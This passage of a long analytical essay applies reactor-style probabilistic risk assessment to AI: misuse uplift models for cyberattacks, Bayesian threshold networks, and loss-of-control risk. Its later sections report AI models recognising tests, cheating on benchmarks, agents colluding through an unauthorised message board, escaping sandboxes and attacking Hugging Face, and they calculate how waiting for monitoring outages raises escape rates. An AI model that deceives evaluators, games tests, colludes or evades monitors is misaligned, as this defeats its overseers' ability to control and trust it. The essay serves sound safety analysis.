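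The committee was more confident about narrower questions, especially those about a country's own equipment. Analysts can usefully estimate whether the communications that control nuclear forces will work, how reliable stockpiled weapons are, and how often a radiation detector at a border crossing will miss its target. They can also help decide which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often. These questions resemble those reactor analysts ask about pumps, but the question about inspections becomes strategic if a thief can learn the schedule.

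The committee also pointed to calculations of which weapons would survive as a way to compare how much each side would gain by striking first in a crisis. These calculations help in choosing forces and alert levels, but they leave out most other reasons for starting a war. Game theory can show how rivals might respond to each other, if analysts know what the rivals know, want and have. The committee thought adversarial risk analysis might suit a case with few actors whose goals are fairly well understood, such as a North Korean nuclear threat against the United States, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. It said Hellman's method of narrowing the range by powers of ten deserved more investigation but was not a PRA and had not been widely tested.

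The committee also concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to officials than an absolute figure. The two-plan example partly supports this. If the chance that anyone attacks in a given year is 1% instead of 10%, every figure in the first table shrinks by the same factor and the best defense stays the same. The defender can therefore choose well without knowing how often attackers come, but still needs to know what they can find out. However, the committee noted that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to calculate a relative one.

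In 2024 the National Academies published a second report, based partly on classified briefings, about how the US government assesses the risks of nuclear war and terrorism in practice. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk. DHS had an overall analysis for terrorism, still based on PRA. For nuclear war, the US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had recently developed a qualitative assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. Its staff produce a separate assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary and update it daily. Officials briefed the president on this work at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis.

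Strategic Command's analysts study each adversary's goals, psychology, information and reasoning, and watch how the adversary responds to American actions. The committee thought this approach paid too little attention to how the two sides' actions affect each other, compared with an analysis that follows scenarios step by step. The assessment also leaves out minor conflicts, as well as the accidental or inadvertent launches for which Barrett and colleagues' fault trees are best suited. The committee recommended sharing the assessment more widely within the government so that others could criticize it. Other agencies either did not know about the DHS and Strategic Command assessments or had dismissed them. The committee did not judge the quality of either assessment.

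Models that represent an adversary's choices need an estimate of how the adversary would respond to each action the defender might take. The committee found that, for long-standing reasons of oversight, American intelligence agencies do not analyze how adversaries interact with US plans and choices, so officials who develop strategy have to work this out themselves from intelligence reports that do not cover it.

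## How AI misuse models reuse the method

Strategic Command can study each nuclear-armed adversary separately because there are only a few. Far more people might use AI to break into computers or make a biological weapon, and most of them are unknown until they act. AI developers and the governments that regulate them want to know how much more harm such people could do with a new model's help, an increase analysts call uplift. It can come from more attempts, a better chance of success or more damage per success.

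Jackson and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which all call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks but leave the method mostly open. The EU's Code of Practice, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, calls for signatories to use "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define the term, and researchers do not agree on a definition.

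Developers now mostly test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level of ability. But test scores don't measure risk, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Two abilities that each look harmless may also be dangerous together. To fill this gap, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) combines laying out the steps from a cause to a harm with estimating how likely and how severe each step is. Rasmussen's team did the same with its trees and failure rates.

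### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The most detailed procedure comes from a group based mainly at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. (Steve Barrett is not the Barrett who modeled false alarms.) The group then applied the steps to cyberattacks in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

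The first step is to choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For attackers, the group uses a five-level scale from RAND that runs from hobbyists to the best cyber units of major states. Its lists allowed 560 combinations. The group dropped those that were unrealistic, rare or nearly the same as another, and kept nine. They include an amateur tricking a company into paying a false invoice, criminals using ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), sabotage of an electric utility and a state stealing missile designs.

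In the second step, the group breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The first two together correspond to the initiating event in a reactor analysis. The third comes from a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. The group includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

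Some tactics can be carried out in several ways, and the group models these with the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. It adds a third gate, CHOICE, for methods that are each enough but rule each other out. Suppose an attacker can smuggle data out through a hidden network channel, which works 40% of the time, or through an insider with a USB stick, which works 60% of the time. If he can try both independently, he succeeds 76% of the time. If he can try only one because a failure would expose him, his chance is between 40% and 60%, depending on how he picks. The CHOICE gate therefore needs the probability that he picks each method, which the National Research Council's committee wanted analysts to calculate from the attacker's aims.

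The third step estimates the risk without useful AI, from police reports, security companies' data and past cases. For ransomware against small firms, the group started from about 700 "affiliates", crews that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal groups. It assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams went after firms of the right size, and that 40% of those both locked and stole the victim's data. About 29% of ransomware break-ins start with a software flaw, as in the scenario. That left about ten crews, with a range of one to 40.

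The fourth step is to find a measure of AI ability relevant to each factor. The group mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run and allow comparisons between AI systems. The two benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay outsiders to find them. The group ranks the tasks in each from easiest to hardest.

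In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of AI ability would affect the attack. They might be told the hardest puzzle an AI system can solve reliably, then asked how likely a criminal gang with that system would be to write working malware. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. For ransomware attacks on small firms, ten factors and five levels of ability required 50 estimates from each expert. The group invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, AI models playing the role of experts made the estimates.

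The sixth step is a computer simulation, like the one for false alarms, that turns the experts' ranges into a distribution of possible yearly losses. An analyst could use it to estimate, for example, the chance that losses exceed a billion dollars.

Some invented numbers show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per crew each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
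| Chance of success | 3% | 5% | 1.67 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | $19.8 million | 3.3 |

No factor even doubles, but the total more than triples. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses AI-enabled harm as the difference between the two totals:

Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm per success. In the table the added harm is $13.8 million a year. The main calculations in that work hold h fixed, which here would reduce the added harm to $12 million.

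### What the nine cyber models showed

In October 2025, the group ran simulations comparing attackers with no AI, attackers with the best AI available, and attackers with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best systems at the time solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the middle case no longer describes the best tools an attacker could get. The group designed its models to be reused with new scores, but this stops working once AI systems solve every task, because the benchmarks can no longer show which system is more capable.

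The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the imagined system raised it further. The largest increase from the 2025 systems was in the amateur's invoice fraud, because AI is good at writing convincing personal emails. The group found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The number of attempts per crew was never the biggest source of uplift. The simulated experts' explanation was that crews that attack more often attract the police and run short of equipment.

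In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The group also found a cause in the calculation, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline might put the number of crews at ten, with a range from one to 40. A common shortcut estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5. If an expert who thinks AI changes nothing answers "ten, between eight and 12", the average falls to 10, a drop of about a quarter.

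The human experts also had trouble. One ignored the baseline and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about chances of success, partly because a probability cannot go above one. In the one scenario with both human and simulated estimates, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios, which have only simulated estimates, may therefore be too low.

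The group tested its review process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that one reviewer read the numbers critically. It is weaker evidence that the nine he accepted are accurate, because he and the modelers could share a mistaken belief about how attacks work.

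### One skill against five defenses

A chain of attack steps has the same weakness as the two pumps in one room. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers pass each of them 50% of the time on average. If success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step only 10% of the time. The average for every step is still 50%, but the skilled half completes the chain 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never does. The attack therefore succeeds about 30% of the time, nearly ten times as often. A skilled attacker is a common-cause failure because the same skill makes every safeguard more likely to fail.

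Murray and colleagues ask the experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the attack has got that far, and multiply the answers. Done correctly, this gives the right overall probability without assuming that the steps are independent.

| Step | Average over all attackers | Average over attackers who have got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
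| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

The third column rises because the unskilled attackers drop out early. An expert has to notice this while estimating a single step, and one who thinks of a typical attacker will tend to give numbers like those in the second column. Specifying the type of attacker in advance helps, since ten-person ransomware crews vary less than hackers in general. Murray and colleagues also take all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so an expert's consistent pessimism affects the overall result. This accounts for differences between experts but not between attackers. The group says that a shared cause such as skill could be modeled as a separate factor, but left it out of the cyber models for simplicity.

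Ignoring skill also distorts the estimate of uplift. If AI turns half of the unskilled attackers into skilled ones, the average success rate for each step rises from 50% to 70%. An analyst who multiplies the averages would estimate that the chance of success rises from 3% to 17%, more than a fivefold increase. The true chance rises from 30% to 44%, which is about 1.5 times as high. Both calculations add almost the same number of successes, 14 or 15 in every 100 attempts. But multiplying the averages overstates the ratio, and the cyber study reports its main results as ratios to the baseline.

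Expert estimates of the average loss can also miss rare disasters. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will estimate $1 million. The group warns that its method probably underestimates the total for this reason, and recommends modeling extreme losses separately.

### A snapshot of attack and defense

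The cyber models cover one year and assume that no one else changes their behavior. The group says it did not estimate how defenders would react to AI-assisted attacks because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true for one year but not for three. The group's own example shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Crews using LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, collected about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and mid-2023. Police in several countries disrupted LockBit in February 2024. The average payout was about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 the next. Meanwhile, the number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 to 95 in a year.

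Attackers also respond to their chances of success. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the expected damage doubles as long as the number of attacks stays the same. If the better odds also attract enough new attackers to double the number of attacks, the expected damage quadruples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure this effect. An expert can allow for it when estimating the number of attackers, but that leaves the adjustment implicit, as it was in the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment.

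The nine scenarios are separate models, so they don't count attackers who give up on large firms among those who attack small ones. This matters when choosing a defense, because if large firms improve their protection, the large-firm model will show less damage but the small-firm model won't change until experts estimate it again. The scenarios include two pairs with small and large targets, meant to test whether AI would let attackers move up to richer victims. The ransomware pair gave no clear sign of this. In the utility sabotage pair, more attackers went after large targets, but successful attacks on them rose less than those on small ones.

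A new kind of attack is harder still to model. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. Steward found the same problem in the comparison of nuclear and non-nuclear rivals. An analyst would have to estimate the number of such attackers directly.

An alternative closer to the attacker's point of view is to estimate the resources an attack takes. Rodriguez and colleagues, as described by the SaferAI group, drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. They looked for the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and estimated how much AI reduces what those steps require. More people will find an attack worthwhile if it takes fewer resources, so these estimates give some indication of who will try. Murray and colleagues instead used probabilities,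 which are easier to define and combine than money, time and expertise, and accounted for the economics in the number of attempts.

### Likelihood in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. Most assessments examine a few well-known dangers, so nobody knows what they have missed. Here the assessor starts with the AI system and goes through its features under four headings: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessor asks what harm it could enable, alone or with others. This includes harm from incompetence, because an AI system that gives a chemist wrong safety advice is dangerous too.

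The assessor then works forward from a feature, as in an event tree, to see where it could lead. He also works backward from a harm such as a regional blackout, as in a fault tree, to see which features would make it possible. Finally, he considers what might spread or amplify the harm, including people who try to exploit the system.

The assessor gives each path a likelihood level and a severity level, each covering a wide range, often a power of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities would be false precision where there is no record of past failures. The severity scale runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a ten-level matrix combines it with likelihood. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind every rating, and a software tool collects the ratings in a report card for the whole system. The UK's National Risk Register ranks pandemics and cyberattacks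 in a similar way.

The procedure's suggested estimate of likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. Multiplying wide ranges produces a much wider one. If the assessor can only place each probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000.

Bands this wide could still settle a dispute like the one between Schlesinger and McNamara, whose positions differed by a factor of a million, but they are poorly suited to measuring uplift of the size shown in the invented table. A risk that triples because of AI can stay in the same band and leave the report card unchanged, while another that grows by a fifth may cross into the next band.

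Murray and colleagues think the procedure is systematic but may leave an assessor with an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method examines a few scenarios in depth, while this one covers many in less detail. Neither method calculates what the misuser would do next. The second of the three probabilities, that someone misuses the ability, is again a number entered for a person's decision.

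### A network for judging thresholds

Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with a proposal that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it. When analysts get new evidence, such as a test result, they enter it and recalculate the probabilities of the events connected to it. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, though a simple one with few arrows, to add up their estimates.

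A network could help decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give criminals serious help, and will release it only if the chance falls below 1%. Two teams test the model and find nothing. Each team misses a dangerous ability one time in five and never reports one that isn't there. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance of a dangerous ability is now about 0.4%, and the developer releases the model. But both teams may have used the same weak method to draw out the model's abilities. If they always miss together, the second test adds no information and the chance is 2.2%, more than twice the limit.

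A network makes this dependence visible because the analyst has to either draw an arrow from the shared method to both results or leave it out. Murray and colleagues expect that arrow to matter more than any number in models like theirs. All their estimates rest on test scores, so if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system hides it, the estimates for every scenario will be too low.

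Bayesian networks can also represent the problem with Brown and Cox's pooled records of two types of attack. They come with rules for predicting what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by blocking one type of attack, rather than just observes. With arrows from the attackers' skill to both their choice of attack and their success, those rules would have given the right forecast if attackers were free to switch. But the analyst would have had to know that skill mattered, and the defender's expert did not know this.

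A fuller network requires many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, can need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for every combination. Jackson and colleagues report that large networks are hard to compute and that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts. Murray and colleagues gave up on linking everything to everything for the same reason. The scenario method leaves out some connections because experts may be unable to estimate all the probabilities a fuller network needs.

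### What is missing from the total

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list open questions in the field, which they do not claim to answer. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors, so the list comes partly from people who build these models. The questions include how much of the range of possible harms a model has to cover, how to check a model against reality, how to use several models together and who should keep them up to date.

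The SaferAI group ran into the problem of coverage in practice. It wanted a figure for total risk that a company or regulator could compare with a limit. But the experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly described scenarios, so the group gave up breadth for detail. The nine scenarios leave out most of the original 560 combinations and every attack nobody has thought of yet. Within each scenario, the group also set to zero the term that analysts normally use for routes they have not listed.

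The sum of such models is a lower bound on the risk only if the included estimates are not too high, as with Hellman's crises over Cuba. Several choices could make the total too high. The group assumed that attackers can fully use the AI system's dangerous abilities, since criminals so far have usually found ways around the safeguards. It left out improved defenses. The scenarios also overlap, because some hackers steal passwords and sell them to ransomware crews, so the same loss could be counted under both theft and ransomware. Some errors make the total too high and others make it too low, and nobody knows which are larger.

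Checking the models against events should be easier for cyberattacks than for nuclear war because cyberattacks are much more common. LockBit alone was behind about 1,700 attacks in the United States in a little over three years. But victims often keep attacks secret, and there are few records of failed attacks, which analysts need to estimate the chance of success. AI systems and defenses are also both changing, so analysts can't tell from a rise in damage alone which caused it. For biological weapons, the main evidence is that there have been very few attacks. This puts an upper limit on past risk, as 66 years without nuclear war does, but gives little idea of how far below that limit the risk was.

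Murray and colleagues propose some tests anyway. One is to publish predictions before an uplift study, an experiment in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Another is to check whether a predicted change occurs. Their model of ransomware against small firms predicts that once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, attacks per crew will rise substantially, enough for security companies to see. If they don't, something in the model is wrong.

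Using several models could also reveal errors, if the models differ in more than their subject. The nine cyber scenarios share two benchmarks, and eight use the same simulated experts, so they could all be wrong in the same way. A scenario model, a network and a cost-based estimate of the same attack would have less in common. If they disagreed, a developer could make a robust choice by looking for a safeguard that does tolerably well under all of them.

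### Why put numbers on it

The SaferAI group advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet, but thinks the models can already help with comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI makes easier and where a new test would reduce the most uncertainty. This is reasonable, though the example of the skilled attackers shows that a comparison with the baseline can be less accurate than the absolute increase.

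Part of its case for numerical estimates is that other industries use them. American aviation rules require that a failure that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A regulator could not set such a limit for AI without some way of estimating the risk. But aircraft makers can use tests of parts to estimate whether a design meets the limit, and there is no comparable test for how many people will decide to attack a hospital.

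The better argument is that numbers expose mistakes. An analyst who says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can defend that claim whatever happens, much as Sherman Kent's colleagues could all agree to "serious possibility" while meaning different odds. If the analyst instead predicts ten times the damage, the prediction can be wrong, and readers can see why. For example, the estimate of ten ransomware crews assumed that 40% of them both lock and steal data. The group said that its sources conflicted and that it chose the figure that was easiest to use. Other sources reported data theft in at least 83% of ransomware cases. Using 83% would raise the estimate to about 19 crews and nearly double the expected damage.

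## When the AI system itself makes the choices

The misuse models treat an AI system as a tool, and the criminals who use it make the hard-to-predict choices. In a loss of control, the AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' intentions, and no human attacker is needed. The system is then both the equipment that analysts are assessing and the adversary. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard methods for estimating cyber risk do not account for this, because they were designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits.

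An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can yet divide a modern AI system this way. They compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs. An AI system's decision rules come from training rather than from a designer, and they change with each new version. A pump in the toy plant can fail in a way that nobody thought of, but an AI system can also find paths to failure that its assessors never listed, which a pump cannot do.

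Developers have already seen failures that were not on their lists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. When some staff used it, it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and restored limited access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents at several developers in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others made up results. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing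 went wrong.

Reactor analysts need test data that resemble real operation, safeguards that do not all fail together, and experts who can judge what the data leave out. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows problems with all three when analysts assess an AI system.

### Tests that the system can recognize

AI models, unlike pumps, can increasingly tell a test from an emergency, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes signs of this that his organization, Apollo Research, found in several models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 1% or 2% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that it might be in a test. In a study that Apollo published with OpenAI in September 2025, the figure for one experimental model rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage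 of its training.

To check whether this recognition affected behavior, the researchers edited the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning. Covert misbehavior became more common when they removed such remarks and less common when they inserted them, though both effects were partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have muddled goals, or that a model still recognizes a test after the remark is deleted. He also asks how far anyone can trust the 80% of cases in which a model doesn't mention a test if it mentions one in the other 20%.

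In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of test and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 100,000, and the rate in real use will be about 95 times higher. This is an extreme case, because a model that can spot a test when asked does not always consider whether it is in one. In 27% of the tests for scheming and about 1% of the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

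Cheating makes test results ambiguous in a different way. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test to find the expected answers.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
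|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Engineers may disagree about how to use a pump's test result, but they rarely disagree about whether the pump started.

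METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehavior was open, since a developer that catches cheating would probably catch worse things too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 45% chance that a new model is well behaved, a 45% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10% chance that it hides its misbehavior. If tests catch open misbehavior 95% of the time and never catch hidden misbehavior, finding nothing raises the chance that the model is well behaved to 79%, but also raises the chance that it is hiding misbehavior from 10% to 17%.

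### Failure rates in ordinary use

Williams and colleagues offer the best evidence that analysts can measure the failure rates of present systems. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and AI graders counted how often it misbehaved. Because the conversations were real, the model suspected a test only about as often as it did in ordinary use. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the failure rates they had forecast.

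They did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden content and lying to users about the use of tools. Most forecasts for three successive models came within a factor of two to five of the real rate, far closer than anyone can claim for nuclear war. The researchers fixed their forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the real rates. The worst of these forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers expected this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies and found it 35 times. They traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can fix.

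For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Brown and Cox made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's system for forecasting crises. The GPT-5.4 result also supports the claim that failure rates are fairly stable, since a no-change forecast does well only when little has changed. When rates moved by half or more, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of 11 cases.

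An AI system's behavior may change from one version to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without asking the user's permission.

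In one important way, an AI model is easier to analyze than a president in a crisis. A developer can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible with the Cuban Missile Crisis. METR wants outside investigators to have this kind of access after serious incidents, partly to learn whether the agent would have done something worse under other conditions. Lewis's group could not determine whether the Browns Ferry fire would have been worse under other conditions.

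Replaying situations works for common failures, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, yet it would happen about once a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. A new model may also have abilities or tools that were absent from the old conversations. And the graders often depend on the chain of thought to reveal a model's intentions, so they could miss a model that had learned to leave its intentions out. The stable rates are mostly for misbehavior that models do not yet hide well.

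### Copies that act together

Counting failures per conversation also assumes that each conversation is an independent trial. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents communicated through a message board OpenAI had not authorized and used it to help each other cheat. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that the cheating led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that about 700 of the agents joined it.

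If each agent had had an independent one in 100 chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to join. The agents ran on only a couple of underlying models and had been given the same kind of task, so whatever led one to cheat was likely to lead others to cheat too. This is common-cause failure, like a bad batch of bearings in both pumps. Unlike the pumps, the agents also influenced each other. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". The agent first tried to delay, then, apparently persuaded, ran an experiment that made its own task fail.

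If the correlation between any two agents' behavior is 0.1, which is fairly weak, testing 1,200 agents provides about as much information as testing ten independent ones (1,200 ÷ (1 + 1,199 × 0.1)). An analyst who treated the runs as independent would report a precise rate that could be far off. Testing agents one at a time would not show how they behave together, because an agent's chance of joining depends on what the others are doing.

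The case may not generalize far, because the agents were working on hacking problems, some of them impossible, and most AI systems do other work. But a safeguard that depends on separate copies of a model behaving independently now needs evidence that they do.

### Asking AI systems about AI risk

When data ran short, Rasmussen's team asked engineers for estimates. Analysts of AI risk increasingly ask AI models, so the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. The SaferAI group did this for eight of its nine cyberattack risk models.

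In those models, the simulated experts mostly judged what human criminals would do with AI, so their errors were like those of any poorly informed expert. When a simulated expert estimates how likely an AI system is to deceive its developers, it is judging systems like itself. A low estimate might mean that the risk is low, that developers have trained the model to sound harmless, or, in the worst case, that the model is lying. Readers cannot tell which from the estimate alone. Asking another company's model would help somewhat, but companies train their models in similar ways. Hobbhahn expects evaluation awareness to appear by default in any modern model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

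The investigators of the July attack faced the same circularity. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk, METR's chief scientist, as saying that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not average out that error, because they would all err in the same direction.

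Investigators could partly check an AI reviewer by planting known misbehavior in the records they give it, much as the SaferAI group planted false probabilities for its human reviewer. They could also read a random sample of the records that the AI had called clean. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records called clean contained misbehavior. This works only for misbehavior that a person reading the record would recognize.

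The human investigators were not fully independent either. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents had been out of containment for about two months. OpenAI also had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

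### Failures that still have a rate

Much of what keeps an AI system contained is ordinary equipment run by people, and reactor methods suit it well. Staff misconfigure networks, monitoring software crashes, and the person on call misses an alert. These failures can happen without any action by the AI system, and they happen often enough for analysts to count them.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an example from September 2026 in which a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. After enough drills and incidents like this one, a developer could estimate how often such gaps appear and how fast its staff respond, but it would have to assess separately whether a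 model would use a gap.

Some invented numbers for a developer's training system show how the two kinds of failure combine.

| Step | Possible source | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| A gap opens in the containment | Configuration checks | Twice a year, for a week each time |
| Monitoring is down | Server logs | One hour in every 100 |
| Staff miss an alert | Drills | 1 in 20 |
| The AI system uses the gap | No steady source | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
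| The AI system evades working monitors | No steady source | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Even with equally reliable equipment and staff, the rate of unstopped escapes depends on how the system uses the gaps. If it uses every gap, at a random moment, and makes no effort to hide, it escapes unstopped about once in eight years (2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.12 a year). If it uses only one gap in 100, that becomes once in more than 800 years. But if it can tell when the monitoring is down and waits for that, like Brown and Cox's patient attacker, it escapes about 1.6 times a year, because a gap that stays open for a week has about an 80% chance of overlapping with an outage.

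The developer can make the risk depend less on the system's choices. If the AI system stops automatically whenever monitoring stops, it gains nothing by waiting for an outage, and the rate is at most about one escape in ten years, as long as the system cannot evade working monitors. Stopping it whenever an alert goes unanswered would also deal with missed alerts. These measures would lower the total risk, and nearly all of what remained would lie in the last row of the table, which failure rates describe worst.

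OpenAI has introduced several measures like these. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a control that stops research models within 35 seconds. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team's own off switch.

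OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring. According to Business Today, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the monitoring would catch agents behaving as those agents did, but weaker evidence that it would catch agents that knew about it, since they might behave differently.

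### Assuming the worst, or settling for a limit

One way to handle the last two rows is to assume that the AI system will use every gap and try to evade every monitor. The analyst then only has to estimate whether it could succeed, which is closer to something a developer can test. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. During training it therefore relies heavily on containment, and it has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out.

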